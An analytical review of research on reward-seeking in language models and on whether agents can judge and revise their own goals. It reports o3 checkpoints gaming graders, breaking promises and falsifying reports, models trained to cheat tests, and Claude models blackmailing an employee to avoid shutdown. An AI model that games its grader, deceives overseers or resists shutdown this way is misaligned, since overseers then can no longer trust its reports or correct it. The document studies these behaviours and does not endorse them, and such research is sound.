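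Δ rose from early to late checkpoints when the two parties included the grader. For other pairs, such as users against the leadership, Δ stayed small and changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but on two other main tests the change was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs.

Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs are weaker evidence against this than they seem. If a model barely distinguishes users from the leadership, absorbing documents about both more thoroughly will leave the difference near zero, but it will make an existing preference for the grader more visible. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with others such as longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and concluded that none of them accounts for the rise.

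Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried the method on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, then finds it can finish the job only with that tool. The table shows how often checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
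|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The early and late checkpoints differed in a similar way on a task that pressures the model to falsify reports. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as serious failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and wrote that it planned to make the promise and break it.

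The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model may already have expected graders to reward finished work. Its honesty after reading that the grader rewards honesty is no more reassuring, because it went against what the model had read about the leadership's wishes.

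### Models trained to cheat, and a failed replication

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that others had trained to exploit their rewards, for example by cheating on tests. On one style of code in the short Python problems, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. Both increases suggest that something broader changed, since a model could have learned a few tricks for passing tests without becoming more sensitive to a grader's preferences about loops. But the cheating version of Kimi still followed the grader less than the ordinary gpt-oss-120b did, so a model's earlier training seems to matter at least as much as training it to cheat.

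*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and found no increase in reward-seeking. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount, kinds of task, or how easy the graders were to exploit. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning of this type does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking, and the strongest evidence that it can comes from a single run at one company.

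### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework describes the pressures on a trait quantitatively, and the paper reports tests of it on a range of models and training methods. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

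An earlier toy model in the blog post *Physics of RL* shows where such a prediction can come from. Suppose a model reasons about its reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn s on average and the others earn l, so the expected reward is

ps + (1 − p)l

The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment. Its equations resemble the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population and which also describes simple trial-and-error learning. As *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) puts it in symbols, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. With two types, this becomes

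d/dt ln[p / (1 − p)] = s − l

Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more than local habits do, and it stops spreading once they catch up.

A simplified example shows the effect of variety. Suppose p starts at 0.1%, or −6.9 in log-odds, and reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.2 in every environment. Local habits reduce that advantage by about 10% with each unit of training. Over 100 units in a single environment, the advantage adds up to only 2, which leaves p at 0.7%. With ten environments, each gets a tenth of the training, so local habits improve more slowly and the advantage lasts longer. If what the model learns about reward-seeking in one environment transfers fully to the others, the advantage adds up to 12.6, which raises p to about 99.7%.

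| Training, 100 units in total | Reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|
| One environment | 0.7% |
| Ten, only reward-seeking carries over between them | 99.7% |
| Ten, nothing carries over | 0.4% |
| Ten, reward-seeking and local habits both carry over | 0.7% |

Whether reward-seeking wins out depends on what carries over from one environment to another. *Physics of RL* found, in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to win out. The post presents this effect of variety as a hypothesis and lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not and that effects from different environments simply add together.

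Reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that variety would favour. As a commenter on the post noted, arithmetic also works in many environments. So does finding out what the user wants and doing it, and the equation would favour that strategy for the same reason. It earns as much as reward-seeking when the grader rewards exactly what the user wanted, but reward-seeking earns more when the grader can be fooled.

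Højmark and colleagues argue that training on a broader range of tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that accurately seeks reward tries to do whatever the grader rewards. Unlike the habit of running right in CoinRun, this behavior therefore can't lose reward when new situations are added to training.

The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run and so are evidence about the amount of training, not its variety. A direct test would train copies of one model for equally long on, say, 5, 50 and 500 environments with graders of similar quality, and measure Δ in each. It would also need to measure how often each copy reasoned about reward at the start, since the growth the equation predicts depends heavily on that frequency. With an advantage of 0.2, p rises by 0.02 percentage points per unit of training when p is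 0.1%, and by 3.2 points when p is 20%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies the same "rich-get-richer" pattern and stresses how much depends on the model's properties before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

### Where the idea of a grader comes from

In the experiments with o3, the model read what the grader's goal was and didn't have to infer it from rewards or behaviour, so the rise in Δ mostly concerns the step from a belief about another party's goal to an action that suits it. That step can be hard, as Llama-3.1-8B usually identified what a character in a story was unaware of but still predicted the wrong action. The late o3 checkpoint recalled the grader's goal and used it to decide whether to keep a promise, and reinforcement learning appears to have strengthened this link between belief and action.

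Before reinforcement learning began, the model had read a vast amount of human text about examiners, employers and people who tell them what they want to hear, and probably about the training of language models too, so the training could build on that knowledge. The documents in the experiment could change the model's behaviour only because it already understood what a grader is and could connect the word with its own situation.

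An agent trained from scratch on a five-by-five board starts with no knowledge of its objective or its grader. Its reward comes from outside the board, and nothing it observes represents whoever chose that reward. In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero no matter how much reward it would earn, so training would first have to produce some crude form of reasoning about a grader by accident. The o3 results don't show how likely that is.

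## What judging and changing one's own goals would require

A model could accurately report its goal and identify exactly what its grader rewards without judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. An agent needs a standard to judge its goal by, and to change the goal it also needs some way for that judgment to alter what it does. Harry Frankfurt described people's ability to judge and change their own goals, and the researcher Michele Campolo has argued that artificial agents could acquire it by learning to reason.

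### Frankfurt's wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a certain desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to crave the drug in order to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and so doesn't want the craving to lead to action.

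Someone who wants a particular desire to lead to action has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the second desire. A "wanton" addict has the same two desires but does not care which one leads to action. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons.

A wanton has no preference about which of its desires it acts on, but it can still reason well about how to get what it wants. The Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead, but nothing in its behaviour suggests such a preference, so it would be a wanton if it has desires at all. Behaviour doesn't always settle this, because an unwilling addict and a wanton addict may both take the drug.

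The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that a person might not care which of their second-order desires prevails. For example, if training gave an agent a preference for being moved by honesty, the agent might have no more reason for that preference than for its others. Watson instead distinguished what a person values from what merely moves them.

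### From wanton to moral agent

Campolo's argument begins with a wanton that several forces push towards different actions. Each force gives every available action a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is the agent's own sense of what is worth doing, which reasoning can influence. In Campolo's example, an animal searching a maze for food is very hungry and slightly thirsty when it comes across some water. With invented numbers, the forces might look like this:

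| Force | Continue towards the food | Stop and drink |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 1 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The animal drinks. Without its judgement, the balance would have been 5 to 1 in favour of continuing towards the food. Removing either of the other forces would not have changed what it did. In Campolo's terms, the animal is moved mainly by reasoning. It is still a wanton, because it has no preference about which force should determine what it does.

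The argument that such an agent could stop being a wanton has five premises:

1. Agents learn to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks.
2. What they learn also works on abstract topics, including reasoning itself. For example, a rule of thumb for estimating the distance to water might develop into one for estimating how close the agent is to answering a question.
3. The agent notices that different forces move it, that one of them is its own judgement, and that it would act differently if it reasoned differently. It then asks whether its judgement could be wrong.
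4. When it compares ways of acting, following reliable reasoning seems more worth doing than following instinct, habit or unreliable reasoning.
5. Agents that know enough and reason for long enough agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing.

The fourth premise gives the agent a second-order volition, and the fifth makes it a moral agent in Campolo's sense. Campolo accepts that some steps may be wrong but thinks an agent might reach the same conclusion in another way.

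### The parts of a free agent

Campolo's essay *free agents* describes a design for an agent that can judge and change its own goals. The agent has a world model, which is like a map of situations connected by the actions that lead from one to another. It also has an evaluation, which gives each situation a number, and it tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial numbers.

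The agent can also take mental actions, which change the contents of a workspace instead of the outside world. It might copy part of what it sees into the workspace, alter it, compare it with something in memory, or store the result. At first the agent doesn't know what these actions do, and it learns to use them much as it does its other actions. A sequence of mental actions can improve the world model or produce a plan, as in many other designs, but in this one it can also change the evaluation. If the evaluation gave blue objects 1 point and red ones 0, the agent could reason its way to giving red objects 2 points, and would then start collecting them.

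A conclusion in the workspace has no effect unless something connects it to behaviour. Campolo uses a robot to illustrate one possible connection. The robot has fixed rules for acting and separate beliefs about value, which at first don't affect its actions. Its programmers have designed it to believe that yellow is the most important colour once it sees yellow. A monitor checks for conflicts between the robot's actions and these beliefs. When it finds one, it stores a better action, forces the robot to take that action the next time the situation arises, and then overwrites the old rule, so that the robot eventually chooses yellow shoes over red ones.

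In a free agent, such beliefs would come from learned reasoning rather than from the programmers. But the monitor would still be built in, and Campolo concedes that an agent with this mechanism might not be completely free.

The essay also concedes that an agent in a simple environment probably wouldn't learn to reason if it gained nothing by reasoning beyond its built-in rules. It would probably pursue the reward its designer chose without ever revising its evaluation. Adding a workspace to the agent on the five-by-five board would therefore probably change nothing, because the agent already collects the blue object on every board and mental actions could not earn it more reward.

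### How well the premises hold up

The first premise has good support, at least for demanding worlds. Training in Sokoban produced planning without a built-in planner, and AdA learned to discover hidden rules by experimenting. Neither result shows that reasoning becomes general in the sense Campolo needs, and Ngo's hard paths hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it often won't.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which nobody appears to have tested. The Sokoban network plans by extending paths across squares, and this method can't be used to judge whether boxes are worth pushing. Language models can discuss that question, but they may have learned to do so from human text about motives and values rather than by extending reasoning learned on other tasks.

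Training can't easily supply this ability directly either. An agent can learn when to revise a goal if doing so leads to more reward, but it is then learning what the reward favours, as with any other skill. Otherwise, training gives it no reason to revise the goal. Reflection that is independent of the reward would have to be a by-product of reasoning learned for other purposes, and the second premise is that this will happen.

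The third premise requires the agent to know fairly accurately what motivates it. Language models have some knowledge of preferences that researchers trained into them, but there is no comparable evidence for agents trained from scratch. If an agent from the yellow-line mazes mistakenly believed that it was pursuing lines, it might carefully assess the value of lines and leave its real preference for a colour untouched.

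The fourth premise depends on what "reliable" means. An animal can check its reasoning about where the water is by going there, but no later observation reveals whether water is worth wanting. It could look for contradictions among its values or consider facts it had overlooked, but a consistent set of values can still be a bad one. Campolo supports this premise mainly by saying what would seem sensible to an agent using its learned rules of thumb. Those rules developed because they led to reward, so they may simply favour whatever was rewarded.

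Campolo assumes the fifth premise here, having argued for it elsewhere. In the comments on *free agents*, one commenter mentioned sociopaths who were taught about other people's values and used this knowledge to manipulate people more effectively. Understanding a value evidently doesn't guarantee adopting it. The same commenter thought the initial evaluation was extremely important, and suspected Campolo of assuming that agents would end up with similar values wherever they started. Campolo replied that some convergence was likely, but that only experiments could show how much.

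The experiments so far are conversations with language models. Campolo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take the role of an unbiased observer, build the best arguments for and against the view that some things really matter, and decide how to act. It concluded that suffering is bad and flourishing is good. Other models, including some without the usual safety training, gave similar answers. Campolo takes this as a sign that the models reason their way to the conclusion. But they all learned from human text, where the view that suffering is bad is about as common as any, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent reasoners would agree. As a better test, Campolo has proposed training a model on text without moral philosophy or politics and then asking it the same question. That text would still include novels, news and everyday conversation in which people treat suffering as bad.

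Campolo also asked Claude to write instructions that would make a language model act on this conclusion. Claude wrote instructions to keep reasoning carefully and to treat specific moral conclusions as fallible, rather than a list of moral rules. Here a model proposed a change based on its own reasoning, but this isn't evidence that it revised a goal, because Campolo had asked for the change and did not measure whether a model behaved differently with the instructions.

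### Why an agent might protect its goals

Another line of argument predicts nearly the opposite of Campolo's. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argue that an agent that reasons well will usually try to keep its goals as they are. An agent chooses between options according to its current goal, and changing the goal is one of the options. If U is the agent's current measure of success, G its current goal and G′ a possible replacement, it should switch only if

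E[U | pursue G′] > E[U | pursue G]

Suppose the blue-collecting agent could plan and rewrite itself. It expects to collect 10 blue objects if it keeps its goal, and 50 red objects but no blue ones if it switches to red. Its current goal counts only blue objects, so keeping the goal is worth 10, switching is worth 0, and the agent keeps the goal. It would switch if somebody offered it 20 blue objects to do so. Bostrom mentions exceptions of roughly this kind, such as an agent that adopts a new goal because others can see its goals and will trust it more. Another exception is an agent that already has preferences about what its goals should be.

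The argument works well for an agent with a single, explicit goal. Campolo's wanton has no such goal. Its hunger, thirst and judgement each favour different actions, so it has no common measure U by which to reject a change. The small trained networks that researchers have examined resemble the wanton more than Omohundro's agent, since none of them clearly stores a goal that it could compare with another. But a lack of resistance to change doesn't mean that the change will be an improvement. If an agent of this kind gained the ability to edit itself, it might make permanent whichever force was strongest at the time.

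An agent could also be uncertain about what is worth doing. Another commenter on *free agents* suggested that it keep several possible evaluations and give each a probability, much as an observer does with another agent's possible goals. An agent that was 70% confident that blue was worth collecting and 30% confident that red was might hear a good argument, change to 40% and 60%, and start collecting red. It would have no reason to resist the change, because it wanted to collect whatever was worth collecting.

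The difficulty with this reply is that the agent must know what counts as evidence about value. The commenter pointed out that cultural differences are a source of error if moral truths are independent of culture, and a source of information if they aren't. Philosophers have not settled whether moral truths are independent of culture. If the designer settles it for the agent, much of the standard comes from the designer. The agent also still has one goal that it would presumably protect, which is to do whatever is most worth doing.

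The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and allows that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Campolo accepts that it may be possible to build an intelligent agent with any goal. They differ more on which agents are worth considering. Omohundro and Bostrom describe what an agent with a settled goal would do, while Campolo describes how an agent without one might acquire one. Which description fits an agent trained in a simple world depends on whether the training gives it a settled goal.

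### Changes of goal that programmers write

Some existing agents change their goals while running, which researchers in AI planning call goal reasoning. One well-known version is goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha tested in a naval simulation in 2010. The agent predicts what should happen at each step of its plan. When something else happens, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal if one is needed, and decides which of its goals to pursue first.

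For example, a program steering a cargo ship might predict open water, detect a lifeboat, and infer that another ship has sunk. Its rules give it the goal of rescuing people in danger and rank rescue above delivery, so it changes course. Programmers chose both rules in advance, so the program has not judged its own goals, although its behaviour could be very useful and might look like judgement to an onlooker.

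In later work, agents learned some of these rules, for instance from a person's corrections or from the score in a game. This makes the agents more flexible, but somebody still provides the corrections or chooses the score. The table compares several ways an agent's goal can change.

| Agent | What triggers the change | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Blue collector, retrained to collect red | A new reward | The designer |
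| Cargo ship with written rules | An event that its plan did not predict | Rules that programmers wrote |
| Cargo ship that learns its rules from a score | An event that its plan did not predict | A score that programmers chose |
| Campolo's robot | A conflict between its actions and its beliefs about value | A belief that programmers supplied |
| Free agent, as proposed | A conclusion of its own reasoning | Learned reasoning and the initial evaluation |

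Nobody appears to have built the last of these. One commenter objected that the design merely replaces the problem of finding a safe goal with the problem of finding a safe process for learning one, which alignment researchers were already working on. This seems right about safety, but it doesn't settle whether the process could work. Campolo replied that one can describe any such process as pursuing a single fixed goal, just as one can describe everything in terms of physics, but that it may be more useful to think of the goals as changing.

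### Training a model on reasons

The nearest evidence from training comes from language models that learned why some actions are better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. One reasoned that it had to act because being decommissioned would stop it from serving American interests, its primary goal. The model's instructions gave it that goal, but its reasoning is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predict.

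The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to consider matters such as honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant also behaved well but discussed its ethical reasons more. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

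Another set of examples worked equally well with about 1/28 of the text. In these conversations, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it never has to decide what to do itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader test of its behaviour than models trained on the artificial dilemmas. This is good evidence that training a model to explain what other people should do can change what the model itself does, even in quite different situations.

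After this training, a model in the blackmail scenario accepted the shutdown, reasoning that a conflict with its current goals did not justify resisting by unethical means. In a sense the model judged a goal here, but the standard it used came from its training. Claude had rewritten the advice in the examples to fit a constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The learning algorithm then changed the model's weights to make such answers more likely. Leaving out the rewriting raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. The model never examined a value it already had, rejected it and replaced it.

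Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show even more clearly in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much the designers' text matters. They first trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Their values might have been more alike if both models had reflected on the examples and reached their own conclusions.

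Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison. The trained models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Sonnet 4 without this training also misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Both results suggest that a model may learn values partly as facts about a character, and only partly as something that guides it in every role.

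It is also unclear how widely such training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did little for behaviour elsewhere. But how well the training generalises is not evidence for or against reflection, because the designers chose the values and the open question was how widely the model would apply them.

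To show that reflection changed an agent's goal, researchers would have to show that the goal would not have changed without it. They could let two copies of an agent reason about a goal, then replace one copy's notes with equally long notes on an unrelated problem. If only the copy with its own notes pursued a different goal in later tasks, and neither the reward nor the designers' text had favoured that goal, the change would be hard to explain except by the reflection. An agent trained from scratch would be best for this test, because an agent trained on human text could have learned arguments for almost any goal.

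A language model may choose its goals outside its written notes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model might choose a goal internally and then write a justification for it, so researchers would also need to examine its internal activity.
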